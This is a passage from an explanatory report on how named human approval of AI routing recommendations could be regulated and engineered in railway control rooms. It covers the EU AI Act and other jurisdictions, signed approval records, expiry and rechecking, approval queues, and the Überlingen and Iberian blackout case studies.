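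Instead, *Article 106* requires the Commission to take account of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems when it writes certain future railway rules on AI safety components. These requirements include logging and human oversight but not Article 26, which is in a different part of the Act. Future railway rules could therefore require equipment that lets a signaller override the AI without requiring the railway to assign a competent signaller to do so, though other railway law may already require this.

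"Taken into account" is also a weaker instruction than "applied". The legislators expect sector rules to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course" but set no deadline. Article 106 has applied since July 2026, so it should influence any relevant rule the Commission adopts from now on.

By contrast, Article 14 will apply directly to an AI safety component of a chairlift that needs an outside assessment, because cableways are in Section A of Annex I. The European Commission can limit particular requirements where cableway law already gives equal or better protection. In Ireland, the Commission for Railway Regulation (CRR) regulates both cableways and railways. According to CRR's *Artificial Intelligence*, the regulator is the designated AI Act authority for cableways but is only preparing for a possible role in rail.

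Oversight could reach the railways earlier through trials. The Omnibus added Article 60a, which lets EU countries allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products to check whether it meets the Act's technical requirements, including human oversight. A country that allows such tests must adopt a framework with a mandatory test plan and clear accountability. The article does not govern ordinary operation.

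### Would a routing assistant count as a safety component?

Even these indirect rules apply only to AI that is part of a regulated product and affects its safety. Under the Omnibus's more precise definition of a safety component, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that serves only to optimise performance, improve efficiency or automate work, in ways unrelated to safety, does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

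ADA-PMB's purpose is to minimise delay, not to provide safety, so whether it counts as a safety component depends on what its failure could do. The European Commission gives two examples of AI in household heating. Software that optimises combustion in a gas appliance is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire. Software that plans heating around a family's habits is not, because its failure leads only to discomfort or higher bills. With a working interlocking and a signaller who makes the safety check, ADA-PMB resembles the heating planner, because a bad overtaking decision would cause delay, which the Commission does not count as endangerment.

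Software that sets routes without a signaller is harder to classify, because its legal status would depend on how the railway protects closed track. A block on 567's branch would protect the maintenance team from a software error. But if the team relied on the software to read the closure list correctly, an error could kill someone, and the software would probably be a safety component.

The signaller's role may also affect whether the software is classified as high-risk. The Commission's statement that human involvement has no effect on classification concerns Annex III. For products, the Commission considers how much influence the AI has over a hazard, and a signaller with independent information reduces that influence. Removing the signaller could therefore make the same software high-risk, which would be reasonable because the software would then be more dangerous.

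### Rules outside the EU

Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, is adapting existing safety law. Railway News' *ORR Launches Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026 UK Rail* (2026) describes six actions but no new legislation. The regulator planned to update its guidance on railway safety regulations by September 2026, and it wants operators to manage digital risks the same way as physical hazards. It will also explore controlled trials, with automated train scheduling among the priorities.

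The mandatory human verification in the reported plan applies to the regulator's own work. The regulator may use AI to help assess applications to authorise trains and equipment, but the AI will not replace the human check. The reported actions do not require a signaller to approve each route that software proposes, so British automatic route setting can continue without that approval.

In British data protection law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. When such a decision rests on someone's personal data and affects them significantly, they can obtain human intervention and contest the result. These particular safeguards do not apply if the organisation's staff are meaningfully involved from the start. The European Commission, by contrast, insists that adding a person cannot take a listed system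 out of the high-risk category.

This gives British organisations a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. Parliament's human rights committee addressed the same weakness in September 2026, when it concluded that a person's mere presence is not enough, but a committee report does not change the law. The overtaking at X is not a decision about an individual under either the Act or the report, so dispatchers are unaffected.

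South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies more broadly to transport. Its category of "high-impact" AI includes systems for operating transport facilities and networks if they could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. Operators must have people manage and supervise these systems and must keep records of their safety measures. The law does not require anyone to approve each output. A draft of the implementing decree would have required operators to publish the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system. The public could use those details to ask about the system, but an investigator could not use them to establish who accepted the overtaking at X.

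SB 833, a bill introduced in California in 2025, comes much closer to a general requirement for human approval. It would require state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure to ensure that a person monitors the system in real time and that a person reviews and approves its proposed actions before it carries them out. At a busy rail junction, such a rule would require a person to approve every route, including the thousands that automatic route setting now handles without difficulty.

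In December 2025, US and Australian security agencies and their partners issued guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and signals. They advise operators to keep people involved in important decisions and to have a safe fallback if the AI fails. They also warn against letting large language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary, so ignoring it does not by itself break the law.

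The table compares the main rules that legislators have adopted.

| Rule | Who must act | Before or after the effect | Is the person identified? | Is a record required? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14, general rule | The provider, by making oversight possible | During use, with no duty to approve each output | No | Event logs under Article 12 | Applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
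| EU AI Act, Article 14(5), biometric matches | At least two qualified people | Before the deployer acts on the match | Yes, in the log | Yes, under Article 12(3) | Applies from 2 December 2027, with exemptions |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer, by assigning competent overseers | During use | The deployer must assign people, but need not generally log who accepted an output | Logs for at least six months | Same dates as Article 14 |
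| EU AI Act, Article 106, rail | The Commission, when it writes certain railway rules | Depends on those rules | Depends on those rules | Depends on those rules | In application, with no deadline for new railway rules |
| UK data protection law | The organisation that makes a significant decision about a person | Before, through meaningful involvement, or afterwards, on request | No | No specific record of each approval | In force |
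| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The operator of a high-impact system | During use, with no duty to approve each output | The system's supervisor, under the draft decree | Documents on safety measures | In force since January 2026 |

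## How could a named person's approval be built into a control system?

Most of these laws leave engineers to decide how a control system should obtain and record an approval. German railways already have a partial model in the *digital order*, the electronic version of the formal orders that signallers give drivers. Each order goes to one train, has a unique number and takes effect only when the driver acknowledges it. Approval of the overtaking at X could work similarly, with a digital signature added.

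### Enrolling the approver

A railway first has to decide who may approve what. Scheller (2025), in *Betriebserprobung* (operational trial), sets out the rules for DB InfraGO's test of digital orders, which began between Stuttgart and Ulm in January 2025. Signallers may send these orders from a workstation only when all signallers there have had documented instruction in the software and everyone who has passed the local examination has an account.

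The control system could accept approval for the overtaking only from a dispatcher whose qualification covers X and is still current. The railway would also have to close accounts promptly when people change jobs. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), recommends in a non-binding guide that organisations assess people after training them to oversee a high-risk system. A pass shows what the dispatcher knew on the day of the test, so the railway would need to reassess dispatchers when the software or track layout changes.

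### Logging in

IEC 62443-3-3 is an international standard for the security of industrial control systems. It has four security levels, which depend on the attacker that the system must withstand. Level 1 covers accidental misuse, and level 4 covers skilled attackers with large resources. The requirements most relevant to approval begin at different levels:

| Requirement | Lowest level at which it applies |
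|---|---|
| Identify and authenticate human users, if necessary as a group | 1 |
| Identify each user individually | 2 |
| Require a second proof of identity, such as a card as well as a password, over untrusted networks | 3 |
| Be able to prove that a particular person took an action | 3 |
| Require a second proof of identity on all networks | 4 |
| Support *dual approval*, a rule that two people must each approve, for actions that could seriously affect the process | 4 |
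| Be able to store audit records on media that nobody can overwrite | 4 |

A control room could meet level 1 with one login for all its dispatchers, but that login would not show who approved the overtaking. A railway that wants a named approver needs at least level 2, and level 3 if it expects the approver to later deny having approved the decision.

These levels measure the threat from attackers, so they are a poor guide to how carefully people should check an AI system. Software can make a disastrous recommendation even when nobody has attacked the network.

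More specific standards are being developed. The European standard EN 18229-1 is meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight under the AI Act, including the competence overseers need. It was still under development in February 2026, according to *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (VDE, 2026), an article from a German engineering association. The rail security standard IEC 63452 was still a draft in September 2026, according to *Sam Sherwood-Hale spoke to Jorge Aldegunde* (Nugent, 2026). Engineers are trying out that draft on a driverless monorail in Santiago de los Caballeros, Dominican Republic.

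Designers must also decide how often the dispatcher has to prove who they are. If a full login takes 15 seconds and the dispatcher approves 30 recommendations an hour, logging in each time takes seven and a half minutes of every hour. A US rule, 21 CFR Part 11, allows a shorter check for repeated signatures. It covers electronic records and signatures at companies that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. Someone who signs with an identification code and a password must use both for the first signature in a continuous session, but needs only one for later signatures in that session, provided that only that person can use it. With a three-second PIN, the dispatcher would spend a minute and a half per hour instead.

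### Showing the evidence

The approval screen should show more than the recommended action. For the overtaking at X, it could show the expected delays with and without the change, the age of the train data and the version of the closure list. The screen could put these next to closures from a separate source, such as the signallers' log of calls from maintenance teams.

The dispatcher doesn't need every detail the software can supply. AESIA recommends adapting the language to each user and gives the example of an insulin pump. Doctors see whether doses are having the right medical effect, technicians see the same information from a technical angle, and patients get an explanation like one their doctor would give. In a control room, the dispatcher needs the plan described in tracks and minutes, while the support engineer also needs to know how close the optimiser came to the best possible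 plan.

### Binding the approval to one output

When a dispatcher clicks "accept", the database might store only "recommendation accepted". If the software then updates the recommendation, nobody can tell which version the dispatcher saw. The system can prevent this by storing the approval with a *hash*, a short code computed from the whole recommendation file. Changing a time in the file by even one minute changes the hash, and with a sound method nobody can practically construct a different file with the same hash.

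The dispatcher's smart card then uses a secret key, which never leaves the card, to compute a digital signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this card signed this exact file.

The file also needs a date and a number that the system never reuses. Trains 1234 and 567 may meet at X every weekday, and without these details a fault or an attacker could reuse Monday's approval on Tuesday. Digital orders have such a number. *Betriebserprobung* (Norwig, 2025), the version of the trial rules in force since December 2025, gives the example YKL-1478-47113, made up of a workstation, a serial number and a train number. The code in Scheller's earlier version left out the train. Neither code includes the signaller's name, so an investigator would have to find that from the login.

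Part 11 also requires a signed record to show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. The signature must be linked to the record so that nobody can copy it to another record by ordinary means. Stating the meaning would help at X, where the dispatcher signs to confirm that the new order of trains is sensible and the signaller signs to confirm that the movement is safe.

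EU law on electronic identification (eIDAS) gives a *qualified* electronic signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one. To make one, the signer needs a certified signing device and a certificate from a supervised provider. Courts cannot reject simpler electronic signatures just because they are electronic or not qualified. A qualified signature would probably add little for train routing, since a dispute about the overtaking is more likely to concern what the dispatcher knew than whether the signature is genuine.

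### A worked approval record

The dispatcher's record for the overtaking could look like this. All the values are invented.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Approval number | DISP2-0418-567 |
| Trains and date | 1234 and 567, 4 December 2026 |
| Place and action | At X, 1234 waits on the loop and 567 overtakes |
| Expected total delay | 7 minutes, compared with 9 without the overtaking |
| Plan version | 1406-A |
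| Time of the train data | 14:06:00 |
| Closure list | Version 311 |
| Model version | 5.2.1 |
| Evidence shown | Train positions, closure list, signallers' log of maintenance calls |
| Approver | A. Muster, dispatcher, qualified for this line until 30 June 2027 |
| Decision | Accepted at 14:07:40 |
| Reason | Less total delay, no closure in the signallers' log |
| Conditions | 567 loses less than one more minute, and no new closure affects either train |
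| Expiry | 14:10:00 |
| Hash | 7f3a...c21e |
| Signature | Made with A. Muster's card |

The hash covers every field above it. The signaller at X would sign a second record containing the first record's hash, to show that both people approved the same overtaking.

The system should require the dispatcher to give a reason for accepting an AI decision as well as for rejecting one, because otherwise accepting would be less work than rejecting. The dispatcher could choose the reason from a short list to save time.

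### Expiry and rechecking

An approval can become wrong within minutes. In Zieger and Richta's design, the software compares a finished plan with current traffic before recommending it. With sign-off, the system needs to repeat this check after the dispatcher and signaller have accepted the plan, since more time has passed.

The control system can't require that nothing has changed, because trains move every second. It has to check for changes that would reverse the decision. Suppose 567 loses *d* more minutes on the way to X. Train 1234 then waits *d* minutes longer on the loop, so the total delay with the overtaking rises from 7 minutes to 7 + 2*d*. Without the overtaking, 567 would catch up with 1234 anyway and still end up nine minutes late. The overtaking is therefore better only if 7 + 2*d* is less than 9, so the first condition in the record is that *d* is less than one minute.

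The expiry time depends on when the decision has to take effect. In the example, train 1234 reaches the points for the loop soon after 14:10, and an approval is useless after that. Asking early does not help much, because the approval then has longer to go out of date. The digital order rules are similar. Scheller explains that signallers should send an order as late as possible but still in time for the place where it applies.

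Expiry suits permissions better than restrictions. If the approval for the overtaking lapses, train 567 stays where it is, whereas a train under an order to drive slowly over damaged track would speed up if that order lapsed. A digital order therefore remains on display in the cab until the driver has carried it out or the signaller revokes it.

### If a track closes after approval

Suppose that at 14:08:00, twenty seconds after the dispatcher accepts, the signaller at the junction beyond X closes 567's branch for urgent repairs. The closure list changes from version 311 to 312. At 14:08:10 the signaller at X, who hasn't heard about the closure, also accepts the overtaking.

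The system now compares the two versions and finds a new closure on 567's path. It cancels both approvals, sends nothing to the interlocking and shows the dispatcher and signaller the reason. Train 567 stays behind 1234, which keeps the total delay to twelve minutes instead of twenty-two. The next recommendation, about a minute later, accounts for the closure.

The recheck has to cover all the track the plan depends on. If the system had rechecked only the tracks at X, it would have found nothing wrong. The interlocking would also have accepted the route, because the loop and the main track at X were free.

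The recheck can only catch a closure entered before the signaller sets the route. If the closure arrives later, cancelling the approval in the database doesn't cancel the route, and the signaller has to decide whether it is still safe to cancel the route. If nobody enters the closure, the list stays at version 311 and the recheck passes.

A closure could also be missed if it begins in the brief gap between the recheck and the route request. The maintenance team's safety must not depend on that gap, so the signaller has to block the branch itself. An old patent document from the European Patent Office describes how staff did this on control panels by putting caps over the buttons for closed tracks and removing them only after a report that the track was clear or the work had ended. An electronic block now does the same job.

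### Passing the command to the interlocking

The AI software should have no means of sending a route request by itself, since a fault could otherwise bypass the approval screen. A separate program can hold the only connection and send a request only after checking both signatures, the expiry time and the conditions. VDE says more generally that providers must build in constraints that the AI cannot override. IEC 62443-3-3 helps because, from level 2, it also requires software processes to identify themselves.

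The interlocking then checks the route as usual. Most route requests need nothing further, but when a signaller enters certain safety-critical commands, German electronic interlockings carry them out only after a second step, the *command release dialogue*.

A patent application from the European Patent Office describes the technology behind one such workstation, which has two computers with independent hardware. An ordinary command goes through one computer. For a command that needs release, the second computer computes a checksum, a short code, from its own display, and the system compares it with the first computer's checksum. If a fault makes one screen show a track as clear when the other shows it as occupied, the checksums differ.

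A smart card signs whatever the computer sends it, so a faulty workstation could display "567 first" while sending the card a file in which train 1234 goes first. Comparing checksums from two computers would reveal the difference, unless both had the same fault.

DB, however, is moving away from safety-rated displays. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the operating level of DB's new control system no longer carries safety responsibility, so DB can use ordinary monitors that need no safety approval. These are cheaper and adequate for approving an overtaking. But if a sign-off were the last protection against an accident, the designers would have to show in some other way that the approver saw the right information.

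The second step applies mainly to commands that remove a protection. According to anonymous study cards on Buffl, a flashcard site, the workstation sets a signal to stop and blocks it as soon as the signaller selects "execute", while unblocking it starts the release dialogue. An approval system could copy this by letting anyone on duty reject a recommendation with one click and asking for a PIN only when they accept one.

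Unlike dual approval, two-step entry has the same person perform both steps. It catches a slip of the mouse or a corrupted display, but a signaller who wrongly believes the track is clear will probably confirm the command just as confidently the second time.

Dual approval in SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, is meant instead to reduce the risk from insiders, according to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*. The guidance suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder. Each organisation chooses which commands need two people, so the catalogue does not settle whether an AI recommendation should.

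### When nobody answers

Every approval screen needs a default for when the dispatcher is busy, ill or away from the desk. In the overtaking example, an unanswered recommendation lapses at 14:10. A single lapse is harmless here, but several in a row suggest that the dispatcher has too much to do. The system should record lapses separately from rejections and alert a supervisor when several occur in a row.

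If the driver doesn't acknowledge a digital order, the signaller has to contact the driver. A signaller may also ask a colleague further up the line to send certain orders. Norwig's rules require the colleague to confirm each order by its number, and if the confirmation doesn't come, the first signaller has to stop the train.

Other industries may need a different default when an approver fails to answer. IEC 62443-3-3 lists three states that an output can fall to during a cyberattack, and the same options apply here: no power, the last good value, or a fixed value chosen in advance. A train signal should go to a fixed value of "stop", while an industrial heater should probably lose power. A pump that cools a reactor should keep running at its last good value, because switching it off could cause the accident that the approval was meant to prevent.

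### A record that nobody can quietly change

After execution, the system stores the approval with the result of the recheck and the interlocking's response. It should also keep rejections and lapsed recommendations, because the dispatcher's catch rate and false rejection rate can't be calculated without them. The AI Act's general logging rules don't require most of this detail.

Each new record can include the hash of the one before, which makes tampering detectable but does not prevent it. If someone changes the record for the overtaking, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next record. That person could also recompute every later hash, so the railway should regularly send the latest hash to an outside body or store it on media that nobody can overwrite.

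Clocks need the same care. In the example, the dispatcher accepted twenty seconds before the branch closed. If the dispatcher's workstation were 30 seconds fast, the record would show 14:08:10, as if the dispatcher had ignored a closure already on the list. iTeh Standards' *IEC 62443-3-3*, a catalogue summary of the standard, lists time stamps among the accountability requirements. At its higher levels, the standard also requires systems to synchronise their clocks and protect the time source.

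Logging can fail, for instance because the disk is full. Under IEC 62443-3-3, such a failure must not stop essential functions. A railway could suspend AI recommendations until the log works again, while signallers continue to set routes themselves.

### Shared logins and shift changes

People share logins when logging in properly is slow. A dispatcher who takes over a colleague's desk for five minutes may keep using the colleague's session, and the record then shows the wrong name. This is less likely if the login uses a card that dispatchers also need for the door or the canteen, because they will take it with them when they leave the desk. Removing the card can lock the approval button while leaving the traffic display on.

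An approval may still be open when the shift changes. If A. Muster accepts an overtaking at 14:07:40 and goes home at 14:08, the new dispatcher is responsible for an overtaking they have not examined. The simplest rule is that open approvals lapse at handover unless the new dispatcher signs them again. Drivers follow a comparable procedure, in which the departing driver passes on the codes for all unfinished digital orders and the new driver uses them to open the orders.

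### Emergencies

Nobody should have to log in to stop a train, because a full login might take 15 seconds, and a train travelling at 160 kilometres an hour covers about 670 metres in that time. IEC 62443-3-3 says that authentication must not hinder emergency actions, and it allows operator workstations to be exempted from the usual lockout after several wrong passwords. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) has a control for actions that people may take without identification. The railway can still record the time and the workstation, and ask afterwards who acted.

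Under an earlier version of the US guidance on dual approval, which Tenable's *AC-3(2)* reproduces, organisations do not require a second person's approval when an immediate response is necessary for public or environmental safety. The current version only advises them to consider the risk in such cases. For railways, the earlier rule is clearer and probably better, at least for commands that stop trains.

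### Stolen credentials

A thief who takes a dispatcher's card also needs the PIN to approve a route. The railway can also limit the damage by accepting approvals only from workstations inside the control room and by cancelling a lost card at once. Signatures from before the theft remain good evidence if their time stamps are reliable. The railway needs to check any signatures made between the theft and the report against door records and phone calls.

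Sending digital orders over two separate channels adds a safeguard. In DB InfraGO's *Digitaler Befehl* (2025), the order goes over the internet to the driver's tablet or phone, usually in less than five seconds, while an access code goes to the cab radio. Someone with a stolen tablet would lack the code. The driver also has to enter the train's location, which the signaller compares with the interlocking's display before releasing the order. If the two still do not match after a call, the signaller deletes the order and rechecks the whole situation.

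### Loss of the network

Without a network, the approval program cannot check signatures or fetch the latest closure list, so it should stop sending route requests. The dispatcher can then telephone the signaller, as German dispatchers do today.

Switching to telephone calls can create conflicting instructions. Suppose the dispatcher accepts the overtaking on screen, the network fails, and the dispatcher then tells the signaller by phone to let 1234 go first. When the connection returns, the program could still find a valid approval for the overtaking. To avoid the same danger, Norwig's rules require signallers to revoke any digital orders still in force and delete those not yet valid before they switch to paper forms. The approval program should likewise cancel everything that is open when it loses its connection. Staff can later log the telephone decision as a late entry.

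Staff could also use a fallback simply to avoid the signed procedure. One of DB's criteria for a successful trial is that they use the old method only when the software is unavailable.

### Staff surveillance

A log of every approval also shows how fast each dispatcher works and how often they disagree with the software. Deine Bahn (2023), a German railway trade journal, describes how the digital order system archives orders and mentions the managers who review the orders their staff have issued. Managers did such reviews before, but a database is much easier to search than paper forms. Under the trial rules, train companies are also to consider whether they need to monitor how drivers handle orders.

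Monitoring can improve safety if it reveals that someone needs training, but it can also make people afraid to reject a recommendation. A railway that introduces named approvals would benefit from keeping an anonymous channel for criticism of the software, like the one DB's routing assistant has now. It could also restrict the named records to accident investigations and agreed safety reviews, record who opens them, and delete them after a fixed period. Managers would then see totals for a control room, without names.

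### What the record proves

If the keys, clocks and storage are sound, the record for X proves that someone with A. Muster's card and PIN approved this overtaking at 14:07:40, on the basis of train data from 14:06:00 and version 311 of the closure list. It also shows that the signallers' log was available on the screen as evidence. An investigator can establish that the closure came afterwards and that the dispatcher could not have learned of it from the list.

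The record does not prove that A. Muster read the signallers' log or understood why it mattered. A dispatcher can select "No closure in the signallers' log" with one click without having looked at the log. The recommendation appeared at 14:07:05 and was accepted 35 seconds later, but the dispatcher may have spent that time checking carefully or talking to a colleague.

DB has recognised this problem with digital orders. When a signaller dictates an order, the driver has to repeat it aloud. The digital version drops this step, and the risk table in Scheller's rules lists the risk that drivers may process the order less deeply as a result. Drivers now have to mark each order as read, and the table lists training as a possible further measure. But a driver can mark an order as read without reading it, and it is much harder to skip the content when repeating it aloud to the signaller.

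## How much speed does human approval cost?

In the worked record for the overtaking at X, the dispatcher took 35 seconds to accept the recommendation, and the signaller accepted it 30 seconds later. Whether this total of 65 seconds is too long depends on how soon the trains reach X and what else has to happen before then.

### The time budget

The *time budget* for approval is the time until the action becomes useless, minus the time that computing, communication and execution take. In the example, the software uses train data from 14:06:00, and the overtaking is useless after 14:10:00, which gives 240 seconds. The recommendation appears after 65 seconds. If setting the route takes another 10 seconds, the dispatcher and the signaller have 165 seconds between them. A one-minute telephone call would cut that to 105 seconds. Replacing the call with a screen would save almost as much time as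 the two people spend deciding.

Many dispatching decisions allow more time for human approval, since ADA-PMB usually covers about the next 20 minutes. But when a power line short-circuits, protective relays and circuit breakers typically cut it off within about a tenth of a second, before anyone could react to an alarm. People can only choose the relays' settings in advance.

Collision avoidance in aircraft lies between the two. Airliners carry TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and advises the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. In a collision near Überlingen, the pilots had 36 seconds between this advice and the impact, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by BFU, the German air accident investigator. One of the aircraft needed about 14 seconds to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, which left its crew at most 22 seconds to think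 and talk. In practice they had far less, because an aircraft also needs time to move out of the way.

### One approver with a queue

These budgets assume that the approver starts reading at once. If other recommendations are already waiting, the time spent reviewing them also comes out of the budget.

A simple model shows how quickly review delays grow. Suppose recommendations arrive at random and one dispatcher reviews them in order. Reviews take one minute on average, but their lengths vary according to an exponential distribution, so most are shorter and a few take several minutes. If λ recommendations arrive per minute and the dispatcher can review μ per minute, the average time from arrival to answer is 1/(μ − λ) minutes. The share of recommendations that take longer than *t* minutes is e^(−(μ − λ)*t*).

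At 40 recommendations an hour, λ is two-thirds and μ is 1, so the average is three minutes. The table shows what happens when the dispatcher gets more work, reads faster or has help. All the numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real control room.

| Recommendations per hour | Approvers | Average review | Average time to an answer | Answers that take over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
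| 40 | 1 | 60 seconds | 3 minutes | 19 percent |
| 54 | 1 | 60 seconds | 10 minutes | 61 percent |
| 54 | 1 | 30 seconds | 55 seconds | 0.4 percent |
| 54 | 2, sharing the queue | 60 seconds | 75 seconds | 1.4 percent |

Going from 40 to 54 recommendations an hour increases the work by 35 percent but more than triples the time to an answer. At 54 an hour, the dispatcher is busy 90 percent of the time, so the backlog from one long review clears slowly. At 40 an hour, about 40 percent of answers would still take longer than the 165 seconds available at X, even before the signaller's check.

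Recommendations come in clusters during a disruption, which makes real waits longer than this model predicts. But dispatchers can take the most urgent ones first, and recommendations that lapse leave the queue. The model still offers a plausible explanation for DB's experience that advice goes unused when there are many conflicts. With only a third more work, a dispatcher who copes well on a normal day may fall further and further behind.

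The third row of the table shows why dispatchers might start skimming. Halving the review time cuts the average time to an answer from ten minutes to about 55 seconds. Suppose it also lowers the catch rate from 75 to 40 percent. If 2 percent of recommendations are wrong, about nine wrong ones arrive in an eight-hour shift, and the dispatcher now accepts five of them instead of two. A manager would notice the faster responses much more easily than the three extra mistakes, because trains run late for many reasons.

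Adding a second dispatcher to the same queue speeds up approval nearly as much as skimming does, without anyone having to read faster. But it requires another salary, while skimming appears to be free.

### DB's argument for automatic entry

Railways can also save time in carrying out decisions. German signallers enter dispatching decisions into electronic interlockings as *route control plans*, which the equipment carries out automatically. To let a train overtake another or skip a stop, they have to change the plan by hand or intervene directly at the interlocking.

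DB's "Autopilot for Interlockings" would take over this entry. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the software turns the dispatching timetable into a valid route control plan and checks it for plausibility, without manual input. It gets the timetable from the present dispatching system or, later, from a planned AI-based traffic management system, and infrastructure data from a separate register. It would also handle the annual timetable change and adjustments during the year, which staff now enter by hand.

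DB expects the new traffic management system to produce optimised decisions "in very short cycles", too fast for anyone to enter them manually. On this argument, a railway that keeps manual entry will lose much of the benefit of better optimisation.

The argument is convincing about typing, but it doesn't settle whether a person should approve each decision first. A dispatcher could accept the overtaking with one click and leave the entry to the software. The dispatcher also needs to see only the decisions that change the order or path of trains, and there may be far fewer of these than calculations. But if such changes arrive at nearly one a minute, the queue reappears, with approval as the bottleneck instead of typing.

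In this project, the software that writes the plans does not choose between dispatching options. DB expects to eliminate much of the manual entry and much of the coordination between dispatchers and signallers, so staff would still do some of both. By August 2025, a preliminary project had shown the benefits, but DB was still planning a pilot.

Automatic entry could also remove a useful check. A signaller who no longer enters the change at X has one less chance to check that 567 may use the track, or to remember that a maintenance team has closed the branch. The software's plausibility check can replace the signaller's only if its data include the closure.

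Researchers are working on even faster systems. In *Self-organizing railway traffic management* (Naldini, Oddi and colleagues, 2026), simulated trains negotiate their routes and order with nearby trains. A control centre merges the results into one plan and repairs any remaining conflicts. The process repeats as new traffic reports arrive. In simulations of a busy line in Lombardy, this approach produced less delay than a leading centralised method. If a person had to approve each new plan, the next report could arrive before the plan took effect.

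Some of the tools shown at a European rail research event in May 2026 could both propose and carry out corrective actions, according to Europe's Rail's *Artificial Intelligence and Automation Take Centre Stage at the Real-Time Intelligence Event* (2026). But several projects there explored how automation could support staff rather than replace them.

### Überlingen, 2002

Keeping a person involved in a fast decision can be dangerous if the person and the machine give conflicting instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two were both flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. His colleague had gone to rest. BFU, the German air accident investigator, found that their employer had tolerated this practice for years during quiet nights.

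The controller noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev crew to descend seven seconds before their TCAS advised them to climb.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | Seconds to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warning of traffic | TCAS warning of traffic | 50 |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins an instruction to descend | | 43 |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advice to climb, as the crew begins to descend | TCAS advice to descend | 36 |
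| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | The crew is descending | 29 |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advice to descend faster | 22 |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports its descent to Zurich | 13 |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advice to climb faster | | 8 |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | 0 |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the advice to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The crew kept descending, as did the Boeing's crew, who were following their own TCAS, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

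The controller could not have resolved the contradiction in time. His first instruction alone took almost eight seconds to transmit. When he repeated it, he didn't know that the Boeing was descending, because its crew didn't report this until 16 seconds later. The two TCAS units had issued complementary advice in the same second.

According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev crew descended against the TCAS advice. The BFU also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted the required procedures differently. Regulators had not resolved this for years, and the crew had only seconds to decide whether to follow the TCAS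 advice.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, was preparing its *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) when the accident happened. The bulletin describes an earlier case in which a controller's instruction was the opposite of the automatic advice, and it recommends that all crews follow the automatic advice.

Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, from a website written by a pilot, notes that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) now agrees with the practice long taught in the United States, where pilots put TCAS advice ahead of the controller's instructions. Once a crew reports that it is following such advice, ICAO's procedures also bar the controller from trying to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

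Pilots still fly the manoeuvre, but they no longer have to choose between two authorities. This rule makes sense for TCAS because the device has one narrow task and coordinates both aircraft. It is a poor argument for always obeying dispatching software, because the software may lack data about a track closure and people have minutes to check.

### The Iberian blackout, 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 shows what happens when a safeguard depends on manual action and there is too little time to take it, although it did not involve a person approving AI decisions. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the blackout affected more than 50 million people, with outages of up to 16 hours in parts of Spain.

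The immediate problem was high voltage. Grid voltage depends on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines produce it, which raises the voltage. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power.

In Spain, operators switched these reactors manually. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the official findings in a briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). In the half hour before the collapse, power flows on the European grid twice began to swing back and forth. Low voltage during these swings led operators to disconnect some reactors. The measures that calmed the swings then raised the voltage again. At 12:32, about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was in use, and operators could not connect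 the rest in time.

Voltages rose at many points from 12:32:00. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further.

| Time | Event | Seconds since the rise began |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise | 0 |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect near Granada | 57 |
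| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz | 76 |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 megawatts begin to disconnect in several provinces | 77 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the European grid | 79 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are out | 81 |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects | 84 |

An operator who noticed the rise at once had 57 seconds before the first large loss and another 19 before the second. In that time, the operator had to recognise the problem, choose the right reactors and switch them on. According to pv magazine, operators had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were providing. Without it, they could easily have used all the available time working out what was wrong.

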